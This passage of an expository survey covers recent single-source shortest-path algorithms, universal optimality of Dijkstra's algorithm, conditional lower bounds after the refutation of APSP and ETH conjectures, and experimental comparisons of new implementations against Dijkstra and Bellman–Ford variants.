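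This works for every graph because the balls are large enough. Suppose the shortest path to v doesn't go through u, and passes through a vertex y whose sampled vertex q is still in the heap. Then q is at least as far from s as u is. If the stretch from y to v were at least as long as the distance from y to q plus the distance from u to v, the route through u would be no longer than the shortest path. So the stretch is shorter than that sum (here 5 < 4 + 3), and the balls of y and v cover it with at most one edge between them. The algorithm fills in the first part when it finishes the vertex before y, and the second part when it finishes v.

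The argument uses the ball of y to measure distances from y, and the ball of v to measure distances to v. These are the same kind of ball in an undirected graph, but they can be completely different in a directed graph, so the method fails there.

The running time has three main parts:

- The heap removes about m/k vertices, at a cost of log n each.
- Relaxing edges through the balls takes about mk time.
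- Building the balls takes a short Dijkstra search from every vertex, which sorts about k vertices. This takes mk log k time in total.

A larger k shortens the first part and lengthens the other two. The best k is √(log n / log log n), which gives a total time of O(m√(log n · log log n)). For n = 2^27, this k is about 2.4, so the sample would contain about two in every five vertices. On sparse graphs, the February 2026 directed algorithm has the same time bound.

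The algorithm computes correct distances for any sample, so randomness affects only the running time. To make the time bound hold with high probability, it abandons any short search that has found k log k vertices and adds that search's starting vertex to the sample. In 2026 Shuyi Yan removed the randomness without increasing the running time.

On denser graphs, the bound improves if vertices are split only until each has at most about m/n neighbours. When m is at least n log log n, the bound becomes O(√(mn log n)). This is the geometric mean of m and n log n, so it is below Dijkstra's bound whenever m grows more slowly than n log n. The February 2026 directed algorithm covers a narrower range of densities.

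### Cheaper balls

Without the ball searches, the 2023 algorithm would take O(m√(log n)) time. Roditty and Kadria reduced the time those searches take by splitting the work into two tasks (*A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, September 2026).

The algorithm first finds the nearest sampled vertex for every vertex. It runs one Bellman–Ford search from an extra vertex with an edge of weight 0 to every sampled vertex, rather than a separate search from each vertex. Relaxing every edge in every round would take too long. On a long path with equal weights, a random sample almost certainly leaves a gap of about k log n vertices, so the search would need about that many rounds and mk log n time.

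Roditty and Kadria therefore relax only the edges of active vertices, meaning those whose estimates fell in the previous round. In the example, the first round sets x to 2, y to 4 and v to 3. The second sets c to 5 and d to 4, and the third changes nothing, so the search ends.

This old version of Bellman–Ford can take mn time in the worst case, but it is fast here. On the shortest path from v to its nearest sampled vertex, every vertex before the last is closer to v than the sampled vertex is, so it lies in v's ball. The path therefore has at most about as many edges as the ball has vertices. After that many rounds, v's estimate is final and v is never active again. A few balls are much larger than k, but with high probability the ball sizes add up to O(nk). The whole search then takes O(mk) time.

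The second task is to find the distances inside each ball. The first task has already found the radius, so the search can stop there without visiting vertices in order of distance. Roditty and Kadria use the recursive search from the February 2026 directed algorithm. This search takes about k√(log k · log log k) time for a ball of k vertices, instead of k log k.

The total running time is O(m√(log n) · (log log n · log log log n)^(1/4)). For n = 2^27 the formula gives 9.4 steps per edge, down from 11.3. Two months later, Grishin and Zabokritskiy's algorithm for directed graphs, which also works on undirected graphs, achieved a slightly lower bound for graphs with a constant number of edges per vertex.

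Building all the balls in O(mk) time would reduce the total to O(m√(log n)). Further improvement would also require changing the rest of the 2023 algorithm, because the heap and the relaxations already take that long. A deterministic version has to find a sample with small balls, and the natural way to check their sizes is to grow them, which brings back the factor of log k.

### Component hierarchies

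An older approach divides the graph into groups by edge weight. Mikkel Thorup used it in 1999 to compute distances in linear time on undirected graphs with integer weights. In the example, keeping only the edges lighter than 4 leaves three groups: {s, x}, {y, c, d, v, u} and {q}, so every edge between two groups weighs at least 4.

The algorithm can now go through the distances in slots of width 4. In the slot from 8 up to 12, it must finish u, d and v in the second part and q in the third. It can take these parts in either order, because any route from one part to another adds at least 4 to the distance and so arrives in a later slot. Inside the second part, it does the same with a threshold of 2 and narrower slots. The algorithm puts only the slots in order of distance and never compares distances in different parts.

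The number of slots stays small because each part is connected in both directions. The edges that connect the second part have a total weight of 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 8, so the distances of its vertices differ by at most 8, and the part needs at most three slots of width 4. The whole hierarchy requires O(n) visits to parts.

With integer weights, an algorithm can compute the slot of a distance from its leading bits and use the result as a memory address. The comparison-addition model does not allow this. For real weights, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a hierarchy algorithm in 2005 that takes O(mα(m, n) + min{n log n, n log log r}) time. Here r is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, and α is the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most 4 at any realistic size. The weights spread over about log r powers of two, and a binary search for the right one takes log log r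 steps. (They also proved a lower bound for a class of hierarchy methods, which the 2023 sampling algorithm does not belong to.)

If r is at most a fixed power of n, the last term is O(n log log n), which grows more slowly than n√(log n), so the 2005 bound is better than both sampling bounds on sparse graphs. If the weights differ by a factor of a billion, log log r is about 4.9. Even for the full range of 64-bit floating-point numbers, a ratio of about 2^2098, it is only about 11. The sampling algorithms improve on the 2005 bound only for weights with a far wider range than most data have. However, their bounds do not depend on the weights, and Duan and colleagues consider their algorithm much simpler and easier to implement.

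### Pivots and certified detours

In their November 2026 preprint *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost*, Gholami and Hajiaghayi claim an expected time of O(m + n log log log n) for any non-negative real weights. The triple logarithm is at most 3 for every n up to 2^256, and the bound is linear once m reaches n log log log n. The algorithm ends with probability 1, and its distances are exact when it does. It uses a hierarchy, but it estimates where each merge belongs from random samples, so its running time no longer depends on the range of the weights.

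The algorithm cuts a minimum spanning tree into about n/log^64 n regions and chooses one vertex in each as its pivot. Every vertex is at most h tree edges from its pivot, where h is about log^64 n. An edge between two regions is at least as heavy as every edge on the tree paths from its endpoints to their pivots. So if such an edge has weight w and joins x and y, the walk from x's pivot to x, then to y, then to y's pivot has length at most (2h + 1)w.

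The two pivots may be much closer together by some other route. The algorithm needs an upper bound on their distance for every edge between regions, and computing exact distances would take too long. It therefore builds a smaller graph with the t pivots as vertices and the walks as edges, keeping only the shortest walk for each pair. It then draws 16t of these edges at random and, for every remaining edge, estimates the distance between its ends in the sample.

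An edge qualifies if the sample gives it a certificate, which is a length λ, no greater than the length of the edge's own walk, such that the two pivots are within Pλ of each other, where P is a fixed power of log n. If at least half of the edges qualify, the algorithm records their certificates and continues with the rest. Otherwise it draws a new sample, which happens at most half the time. Once 32t or fewer edges remain, each uses its own length as its certificate. Because each successful sample at least halves the number of remaining edges, the scans take O(m + n) expected time in total. The estimates can be too high, but they never fall below the length of a real walk, and the algorithm later computes the final distances from the original weights.

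Let d = Pλ be the detour length for an edge of weight w. The edge is radial if d ≤ w/2 and a macro edge otherwise. A macro edge's certificate gives its weight to within a polylogarithmic factor. Edges inside a region also count as radial, with d = 0.

### Copies of each vertex

For the radial edges, the algorithm gives each vertex v a number J. Some real walk from v to its pivot has length at most J, and crossing a radial edge of weight w changes J by at most 1.5w. These bounds limit how far J can rise and fall again along a shortest path. Suppose a path starts at a vertex with J = 10, follows radial edges to one with J = 160, and returns to one with J = 10. J rises by 150 on the way, so the path's length L is at least 100. A detour goes from the first vertex to its pivot, follows the pivot routes of the crossed edges, and then walks from the last pivot to the last vertex. Its length is at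 most 10 + L/2 + 10, which is less than L, so the original path was not shortest. The detour walks to a pivot at the start and away from one at the end, and some of its known routes run the wrong way, so it needs edges that work in both directions.

Along any run of radial edges on a shortest path, J therefore falls and then rises, apart from fluctuations of up to a factor of 16. Gholami and Hajiaghayi use this to build a directed graph whose states are copies of the vertices. Inward states represent paths on which J is falling, and outward states those on which it is rising. The algorithm divides the values of J into shells whose boundaries grow by a factor of 16, and each state covers two neighbouring shells. A path can switch from inward to outward without adding length, but it can return to an inward state only by crossing a macro edge.

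Each vertex needs only a constant number of states. Every shortest path from s appears in the state graph with its true length. Some copies of a vertex may receive a higher value, so the algorithm returns the lowest one.

### Processing the states in slots

The algorithm arranges the states in a hierarchy, as Thorup did with parts of a graph. Groups of states merge as a threshold on the length of transitions rises, and each group handles distances in slots no wider than its threshold. In Thorup's hierarchy, no edge lighter than the threshold joins two parts, so their order doesn't matter. The state graph can have short transitions between subgroups because transitions have directions. But these transitions cannot form a cycle, since the subgroups on the cycle would already have merged at a lower threshold. The algorithm can therefore order the subgroups so that every short transition points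 forward, and it goes through them in this order in every slot.

Most subgroups need no processing in a given slot. The algorithm stores unvisited neighbours in runs, with one minimum estimate for each run, and skips a run after a single check if that minimum isn't due. It also closes a group permanently once the distance since the first arrival passes a bound on the group's diameter in the original undirected graph, because every shortest path into the group must have arrived by then. With these two rules, checks that find nothing due take O(n) time in total.

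### Where the third logarithm comes from

The triple logarithm enters mainly in two places. The first is the computation of J, which is itself a shortest-path problem. The algorithm divides the graph into connected sets of fewer than log^64 n vertices and builds a separate small hierarchy for each. A set of k vertices takes about log log k time per vertex. If k is log^64 n, then log log k is 6 + log log log n. For n = 2^27, the triple logarithm is about 2.25, much smaller than the constant 6.

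The second is the main hierarchy, which requires placing each of about n merges at the right power of two. Pettie and Ramachandran had to search all log r powers. The certificates narrow the range for each merge to O(log log n) consecutive powers, and a binary search among these takes O(log log log n) steps.

The table gives the values of the formulas for n = m = 2^27, ignoring constants.

| Algorithm | Bound for sparse graphs | Steps per vertex |
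|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra, with the 1984 heap | m + n log n | 28 |
| Thorup, 1999, integer weights | m | 1 |
| Pettie and Ramachandran, 2005 | mα(m, n) + n log log r | about 9 if r is a billion |
| Duan and colleagues, 2023 | m√(log n · log log n) | 11.3 |
| Roditty and Kadria, September 2026 | m√(log n) · (log log n · log log log n)^(1/4) | 9.4 |
| Gholami and Hajiaghayi, November 2026 | m + n log log log n | 3.2 |

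The last value applies only to graphs too large for any computer to store. The main construction assumes that n is larger than log^64 n, which first holds at about 2^589 vertices. On smaller graphs, the algorithm treats the input as having constant size and searches it directly.

The claim also needs independent checking. The proof is more than 40 pages long and depends on several new constructions working together, including the certificates, the state graph and the slot schedule. The improvement would be far larger than the one in September, which saved only a fourth root of a double logarithm. Elmasry's bound for negative real weights was a similarly large claim, and it turned out to be wrong.

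## Proofs of optimality: what cannot be improved

An algorithm puts an upper limit on the time a problem needs. To measure how much room for improvement remains, researchers also need lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm in a stated model can take fewer than a given number of steps. The most precise lower bound for shortest paths applies to listing the vertices in order of distance, as Dijkstra's algorithm does. With the right heap, Dijkstra's algorithm matches that bound on every graph.

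### Three standards of optimality

An algorithm is worst-case optimal if no other algorithm's step count grows more slowly on the hardest input with n vertices and m edges. Dijkstra's algorithm with the 1984 heap meets this standard for listing vertices in order of distance from a source s, because listing the vertices of a star in this order sorts the n numbers on its edges. But a worst-case optimal algorithm can be slow on easier graphs. On a path that starts at s, only one order is possible and finding it takes no comparisons, yet an algorithm that took n log n steps on every such path could still be worst-case optimal.

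On every graph, a universally optimal algorithm is at most a constant factor slower than any algorithm designed for that graph alone, when each runs on the weights that are worst for it. The constant is the same for every graph.

Instance optimality applies the same test to every set of weights, and no algorithm can pass it for listing vertices in order. On a star with a million edges, for each possible order there is a program that first checks whether that order is correct, which takes 999,999 comparisons, and sorts only if the check fails. The program is always right and is fast on inputs with that order. An instance-optimal algorithm would have to match every such program on the inputs where it is fast, so it would sort every list in linear time, which is impossible.

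### Counting the possible orders

*Universal Optimality of Dijkstra via Beyond-Worst-Case Heaps* (Haeupler, Hladík and colleagues, 2023) extended universal optimality from distributed computing to sequential algorithms. Its lower bound depends on D, the number of ways a graph's vertices can be ordered by distance from the source under different edge weights.

An order that starts with s is possible exactly when every other vertex has an edge from some earlier vertex. The condition is necessary because the last edge of a shortest path comes from a closer vertex. To show that it is also sufficient, we can choose one edge into each vertex after s from an earlier vertex, set its weight to the difference between their positions in the order, and give every other edge the weight n. The vertices then have distances 0, 1, 2 and so on, in the desired order. In the four-vertex example, t cannot come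 directly after s, because its edges come from a and b. That leaves four orders, so D is 4: s, a, b, t; s, a, t, b; s, b, a, t; and s, b, t, a.

Each comparison at best halves the number of orders that remain possible, so some weights force at least log D comparisons. The algorithm also has to read the edges, so the lower bound for every graph is of order m + log D. The table gives the values for a star, a path, and the graph made by joining the two at s.

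| Graph | Edges | log D | Edges + log D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star with 1,024 leaves | 1,024 | 8,769 | 9,793 |
| Path with 1,048,576 edges | 1,048,576 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| Both, joined at s | 1,049,600 | 20,481 | 1,070,081 |

The joined graph has a larger log D than the star because each leaf can fall anywhere along the path.

### The working-set bound

Dijkstra's algorithm with the 1984 heap handles the star and the path well, but it can waste time on the joined graph. If the whole path is shorter than any edge of the star, the algorithm finishes every path vertex before any leaf, so the 1,024 leaves stay in the heap while it processes the path. Removing each path vertex can then take about log 1,025, or 10, steps, for a total of about 10.5 million, which is ten times the lower bound.

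Yet the path vertices should be easy to remove, because each one enters the heap just before it leaves. Haeupler and colleagues define the working set of a vertex as the vertex itself and all the vertices that enter the heap while it is there. A heap has the working-set bound if removing a vertex with a working set of size W takes O(log W) time, averaged over the run, and every other operation takes constant time.

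In the joined graph, every path vertex after the first has a working set of size 1, so removing it takes constant time. Each leaf stays in the heap while the whole path passes through it, so its working set contains more than a million vertices, and the logarithm of that size is about 20. If the first path vertex enters the heap before the leaves, its working set has size 1,025. The logarithms then add up to about 1,024 × 20 + 10 = 20,490, almost exactly log D.

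Earlier heaps had similar guarantees but could not lower an estimate in constant time, which Dijkstra's algorithm does up to once per edge. The new heap is a list of smaller Fibonacci heaps, with the newest vertices at the front. Each heap's size is roughly the square of the one before, such as 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Removing a vertex from the last of these takes about 16 steps. If the heap in front of it is nearly full, the vertex's working set contains about 256 newer vertices, so log W is at least 8 and the number of steps is within a factor of two of the target. A million vertices need only about five inner heaps, so the algorithm can track their minimums with bit operations on a machine word.

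### Why the two bounds meet on every graph

As the close match in the joined graph illustrates, the logarithms of the working-set sizes add up to O(log D) in any run on any graph.

We can see why by numbering the vertices as they enter the heap. In the four-vertex example, s, a, b and t get the numbers 1 to 4. Vertex a leaves after b enters, so its stay covers the numbers 2 to 3. The stay of b covers 3 to 4, and those of s and t cover one number each. The working-set sizes are the lengths of these intervals, which are 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their logarithms add up to 2, which equals log D in this example.

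An order respects these stays if x comes before y whenever x left the heap before y entered. In the example, s must come first and a must precede t, but b can go anywhere after s, which gives three such orders. Every order that respects the stays is a possible distance order, because a vertex enters the heap only after the vertex that led to it has left. There are therefore at most D such orders.

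The last step is a lemma that Van der Hoog and colleagues published in 2025, which bounds the sum of the logarithms of the interval lengths by a constant times the logarithm of the number of orders that respect the intervals. Intuitively, a vertex with a long interval overlaps many others, and vertices that overlap can trade places in the order. The removals therefore take O(n + log D) time in total, and the whole algorithm takes O(m + log D), which matches the lower bound.

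If only comparisons are counted, a small gap remains. The path requires no comparisons, but the heap may still make a number of them proportional to n. Haeupler and colleagues close this gap using bottlenecks, vertices whose minimum number of edges from s is shared by no other vertex. A breadth-first search finds them without reading any weights. The algorithm keeps them out of the heap and computes their distances by addition. In the joined graph, every path vertex after the first is a bottleneck, and the number of comparisons falls to order log D, about 20,000, although reading the graph still takes a million steps.

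### Shorter proofs and a related sorting problem

The first full version of the proof was more than 50 pages long and used fusion trees, a complicated data structure for integers. *Simpler Universally Optimal Dijkstra* (2025) replaces working sets with timestamps, which record when each vertex entered the heap, and needs only Fibonacci trees and simple bit operations. The rewritten version by Haeupler and colleagues also has a shorter main argument, thanks to the interval lemma. Both proofs assume a word RAM. It is an open problem whether a pointer machine, which can only follow links between memory cells, can achieve universal optimality.

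The same ideas also solve a problem that goes back to a 1968 conjecture by Kislitsin. The task is to sort n numbers with as few further comparisons as possible, given the results of some earlier ones. If T orders are consistent with the known results, log T more comparisons are necessary. In 2025, Haeupler, Hladík, John Iacono and others gave an algorithm that makes O(log T) comparisons and takes O(m + n + log T) time, where m is the number of known results. It is a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm in which a number enters the heap once all the numbers known to be smaller have left.

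### Distances without the order

This optimality proof doesn't conflict with the faster algorithms of 2025 and 2026, because those algorithms return only distances and never sort all the vertices by distance. Finding the order is harder. Given a correct order, an algorithm can compute all the distances in O(m) time by relaxing each vertex's outgoing edges in that order. But getting the order from the distances requires sorting them, which takes n log n time in the worst case.

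The proof also implies that a better distance algorithm can be faster by more than a constant factor only on graphs with far more than 2^m possible orders, such as sparse graphs with a large frontier. If log D is at most proportional to m, Dijkstra's algorithm with the new heap already computes the distances in linear time. In the joined graph, for example, log D is only 2% of m.

Nobody has proved that computing distances alone takes more than order m + n time, which is needed just to read the graph and write the output. *The sorting barrier for SSSP is broken twice over* (2026), an entry in an online list of open problems last checked in August 2026, gives no stronger lower bound, and the preprints of that autumn lowered only the upper bound. If the proof by Gholami and Hajiaghayi is correct, the gap for undirected graphs is at most a factor of log log log n.

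The counting argument cannot raise the lower bound enough to close the gap. The shortest-path tree determines the distances. Each vertex other than s uses one of its incoming edges in this tree, so the number of possible trees is at most the product of the numbers of incoming edges. In the four-vertex example, that is 2 for a, 1 for b and 2 for t, so at most 4 trees. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Each logarithm is smaller than the factor itself, so the sum is at most m. Counting trees can therefore never prove that more than m comparisons are necessary, and a stronger lower bound would need a different kind of argument.

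Pettie and Ramachandran proved a stronger lower bound in 2005, but it covers only algorithms that also output a separated order. In such an order, the nearer of two vertices must come first if their distances from s differ by at least the weight of the heaviest edge on the path between them. Suppose s is the center of a star in which each arm has two edges of equal weight. Arms with edge weights 1 and 3 end at distances 2 and 6. The difference of 4 exceeds the heaviest weight, 3, so the end of the shorter arm must come first. Arms with edge weights 2 and 3 end at distances 4 and 6, which differ by only 2, so either order is allowed.

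A separated order therefore sorts the arms roughly, by scale. With many arms, this can take about log log r comparisons per arm, where r is again the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, which gives the same n log log r term as in Pettie and Ramachandran's own algorithm. The bound doesn't apply to Gholami and Hajiaghayi's algorithm because it doesn't have to produce a separated order. On this star it can process a longer arm before a shorter one, since every route between arms passes through s.

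### Lower bounds that rest on a hypothesis

Because known unconditional lower bounds are weak, researchers often prove conditional ones, which show that a fast algorithm for one problem would give a surprisingly fast algorithm for another. Such a bound relies on the unproven hypothesis that the second problem is hard.

The obvious way to compute the diameter of a graph, the largest distance between any two vertices, is to run a search from every vertex. This takes about n² time on a sparse unweighted graph with n vertices. A reduction that goes back to 2013 work by Liam Roditty and Virginia Vassilevska Williams suggests that this is close to optimal. It starts from the orthogonal vectors problem, where the input is two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones and the task is to decide whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second have no 1 in the same position.

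The corresponding graph has a vertex for each vector and each position, with an edge from each vector to every position where it has a 1. Two more vertices, the hubs, are joined to each other and to every position. Each vector in the first list is joined to one hub, and each vector in the second list to the other. Any two vertices are then within distance 2, except possibly two vectors from different lists. Those are at distance 2 if they have a 1 in the same position, and at distance 3, through both hubs, if they don't. The diameter is therefore 3 exactly when an orthogonal pair exists.

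With a million vectors in each list and 100 positions, the graph has about two million vertices and at most 202 million edges, while exhaustive search would check a trillion pairs of vectors. A near-linear diameter algorithm would therefore find orthogonal vectors far faster. According to the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, for any fixed ε > 0, no algorithm solves that problem in n^(2−ε) time for every number of positions proportional to log n.

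Other bounds rested on the long-standing conjecture that no algorithm solves all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the distance between every two vertices, in n^(3−ε) time on dense graphs. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the conjecture with an algorithm that takes O(n^2.9995) time on directed graphs with integer weights of polynomial size. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the algorithm. The paper also refutes the 3SUM hypothesis, which holds that finding three of n integers that add up to zero takes about n² time. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, gave a different algorithm for 3SUM and a deterministic one for all-pairs shortest paths with real weights.

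The improvement is tiny. Ignoring constants, n^0.0005 doesn't reach 2 until n is 2^2000. But it removes the conditional bounds for problems that reduce to all-pairs shortest paths, such as finding the lightest triangle in a graph. That reduction copies the vertices into four layers and makes each edge lead from one layer to the next. The distance from a vertex in the first layer to its copy in the fourth is then the weight of the lightest triangle through it. The conjectured n³ bound for this problem rested on the hypothesis, and the problem now has a slightly faster algorithm. None of these conditional bounds applied to maximum flow or single-source shortest paths, where the new algorithms' running times are already close to the time needed to read the input.

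### The October 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time. The strong version (SETH) is that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT, with k variables per condition, in 2^((1−ε)n) time.

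OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that ETH is false, and Anthropic released its own proof within hours. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT and counts the solutions for every fixed k in 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))) time, up to a polynomial factor. Since log log n / √(log n) tends to zero, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0, which refutes both hypotheses.

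The exponent shrinks very slowly relative to n. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would equal n at 65,536 variables, which is no better than trying every assignment. It would fall to n/2 only at 2^256 variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this general design, called a grid algorithm, gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

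Both companies said they had checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes ETH. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote on 28 October that he had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof.

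Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are leading an independent examination. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reported that UC San Diego described the examination on 19 November and that, according to the examiners' public forum, taking part does not mean certifying the result. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave another argument against ETH in a preprint dated 25 November. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reported that some academics objected to how OpenAI had picked its own experts before publication. Several separate proofs and a machine check make an error in the main claim unlikely, although the examination was still under way in November.

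### Which conditional bounds survive

If ETH is false, the bounds based on it lose their proofs. Some of them would be false, but others could still hold. For example, finding a largest independent set (vertices with no edges between them) or a smallest vertex cover (vertices that touch every edge) reduces to 3-SAT with little growth in size, so both problems would have algorithms that take 2^(o(n)) time, which ETH rules out.

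The new algorithms don't help if the solution has to be connected. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) attributes this to the number of variables. The natural way to express connectivity in 3-SAT is to store each vertex's parent in a spanning tree, which takes about log n variables per vertex. With n log n variables, the exponent in the new bound grows to about n√(log n) · log log n, which is worse than trying all 2^n sets of vertices. For a similar reason, the travelling salesman problem still takes roughly 2^n time.

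Many bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose using the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It says that no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time on inputs of length L, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because n log log n / √(log n) is larger than n^(1−ε) for every large enough n. Brunner and colleagues prove that a reduction from 3-SAT that turns an input of size s into a problem of size about s^b rules out algorithms that take 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) time on problems of size N. The reduction to planar graphs squares the size, for instance, so b is 2. The table shows what each hypothesis rules out, leaving out polynomial factors:

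| Problem | Under ETH | Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Independent set, vertex cover | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| A cycle through every vertex of a planar graph | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Travelling salesman, points in the plane | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| One vertex from each of k rows of k, all joined to one another | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

The new hypothesis cannot distinguish between exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor, so the bound in the last row weakens the most. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) instead derives bounds from a standard assumption about problems with a small parameter, such as finding k vertices that are all joined to one another.

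The diameter bound also survives because it follows from the orthogonal vectors conjecture, although there is now one less reason to believe the bound. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would refute SETH, but refuting SETH does not give such an algorithm. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that the conjecture remains open and that it also implies the known lower bound for dominating set, the problem of finding k vertices such that every other vertex is next to at least one of them.

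Chukhin also proves unconditional bounds for circuits of constant depth. Such circuits need at least n^(k−δ) gates to find a dominating set of size k, for every fixed δ > 0 and large enough n, so exhaustive search is nearly optimal in this model. Comparable bounds for unrestricted circuits are far out of reach, since nobody has yet proved that any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, needs more than a linear number of gates.

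## Running the new algorithms on real inputs

Only an implementation can show whether a new algorithm is faster than an old one on a given road network. By November 2026, researchers had timed code for the 2023 shortest-path algorithm for negative weights and the 2025 shortest-path algorithm for directed graphs. For maximum flow, they had implemented parts of the almost-linear algorithm and all of a newer algorithm, though that implementation was impractical.

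### Negative weights

Cassis, Karrenbauer and Nusser (2025) based their code on the algorithm of Bringmann and colleagues, which Cassis had helped to design. They compared it with GOR, a variant of Bellman–Ford by Andrew Goldberg and Tomasz Radzik that already had a highly tuned implementation. Both programs ran on a single core of a 2.5 GHz Intel Xeon server with 256 GB of memory, on graphs with 500,000 to 20 million edges.

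The new code departs from the published algorithm in several places. Before cutting the graph, the algorithm grows balls from about 50 log n random vertices to estimate which vertices have a large part of the graph close by. Using a fortieth as many random vertices made the whole program up to almost four times faster, and using just one worked about as well. The code also starts with a smaller limit on the number of negative edges in a path. In most of the test graphs, every cycle has an average weight of at least 1 per edge. If a path has k negative edges and a total length of at most 0, any path back to its start must therefore have length at least k. So the limit can start at the graph's diameter, with negative weights counted as 0, whenever that is below n. On random graphs this saved almost a factor of ten. Such changes can break the proven time bound, but the distances remain correct.

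Several of the test graphs come from a 2009 study, each designed to slow down a particular variant of Bellman–Ford. For graphs with a million edges, GOR took 0.014 seconds on the easiest and 720 seconds on the hardest, while the new code took between 0.7 and 1.1 seconds on all of them. But these graphs contain no cycles, so on them the new code reduces to a simple linear-time routine. For a fairer test, Cassis and colleagues shuffled the vertex numbers and added five times as many random edges, heavy enough to leave the shortest paths unchanged.

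| Test graphs | New code compared with GOR |
|---|---|
| US road network, original weights | 5.4 times slower |
| US road network, some weights made negative by prices | 6.1 to 7.1 times slower |
| Random graphs | slower at every size, though both were fast |
| Hard graphs with added edges, two families | slower at every size |
| Hard graphs with added edges, two other families | faster at every size |
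| Hard graphs with added edges, fifth family | slower only at the smallest size |
| Graphs with shifted prices | faster, at best by almost 100 times |

The last family came from a failed attempt by Cassis and colleagues to improve their program by replacing its hybrid of Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman–Ford with GOR. On one family of graphs, GOR became extremely slow because the prices that the new algorithm had computed turned the graph into a very hard input for GOR. They kept these graphs as a separate test.

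The new code is slower than GOR on the road map, where GOR runs far below its worst case, but much safer on inputs that are bad for GOR. With a simpler priority queue than the published one, its running time should grow roughly as m log³ m on sparse graphs. Over the tested sizes that function is almost indistinguishable from m^1.2, and most of the measured running times grew at about that rate, which is consistent with the theory. However, a fortyfold range of sizes is too narrow to rule out a true power of 1.2. Detecting negative cycles remains a weakness. The published method reports a negative cycle when the program exceeds a time budget. Cassis and colleagues consider this impractical and instead count how often each estimate improves.

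### The 2025 algorithm against Dijkstra's

In *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025) compared the algorithm with a standard binary-heap version of Dijkstra's. They wrote both in C++ and ran them on a desktop with a 2.9 GHz Intel Core i5 and 32 GB of memory, averaging five runs per graph.

| Graph | Vertices | Dijkstra | 2025 algorithm | Ratio |
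|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 3 edges per vertex | 131,072 | 0.029 s | 0.082 s | 2.8 |
| Random, 3 edges per vertex | 33.6 million | 21.8 s | 82.6 s | 3.8 |
| US road network, travel times | 23 million | 4.6 s | 19.3 s | 4.2 |
| Square grid, straight-line distances | 16.8 million | 2.9 s | 9.9 s | 3.4 |
| Square grid, random weights | 16.8 million | 6.1 s | 19.7 s | 3.2 |

Dijkstra's algorithm won on every graph. Above 50,000 vertices, the new algorithm took between 2.6 and 5.1 times as long.

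These times are for a version that leaves out the published algorithm's first step, vertex splitting. The proof needs this step, but the test graphs already have few edges per vertex. Including the step made the program another 3.3 to 4.7 times slower on road networks. On a random graph with 8.4 million vertices, the program took 184 seconds with the step and 15 without it, compared with 4.5 for Dijkstra's algorithm. On the largest graphs, the version with the step ran out of memory.

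Writing the code also uncovered a flaw in the 2025 paper. A vertex can enter a queue with one distance estimate and then get its final, lower distance from a deeper recursive call that reaches it by another route. The old entry stays in the queue, and when the queue later returns it, the algorithm explores everything beyond that vertex a second time, which the proof of the time bound had ruled out. Castro and colleagues fixed this by deleting each vertex from the queue as soon as its distance is final. The deletions don't change the asymptotic bound, and the algorithm's designers confirmed both the flaw and the fix.

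Another test used the Lightning Network, a payment network built on Bitcoin, with up to about 15,000 nodes. Castro and colleagues cite that work under an earlier title, *Outperforming Dijkstra on Sparse Graphs*. The later version, *An Empirical Evaluation of BMSSP and Dijkstra's Algorithm for the Lightning Network* (2025), is more cautious and concludes that practical speedups will probably need better implementations and a better understanding of how the algorithm interacts with hardware. (BMSSP, for bounded multi-source shortest path, is the recursive subproblem of the 2025 algorithm.)

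### Where the time goes

Part of the slowdown comes from constant factors. Dijkstra's algorithm compares plain numbers, while the 2025 algorithm compares labels with four entries (length, number of edges, vertex and previous vertex) to break ties. It also finds medians repeatedly. Castro and colleagues used a selection routine that was about ten times faster than the textbook one in benchmarks, so a more literal implementation would have been slower.

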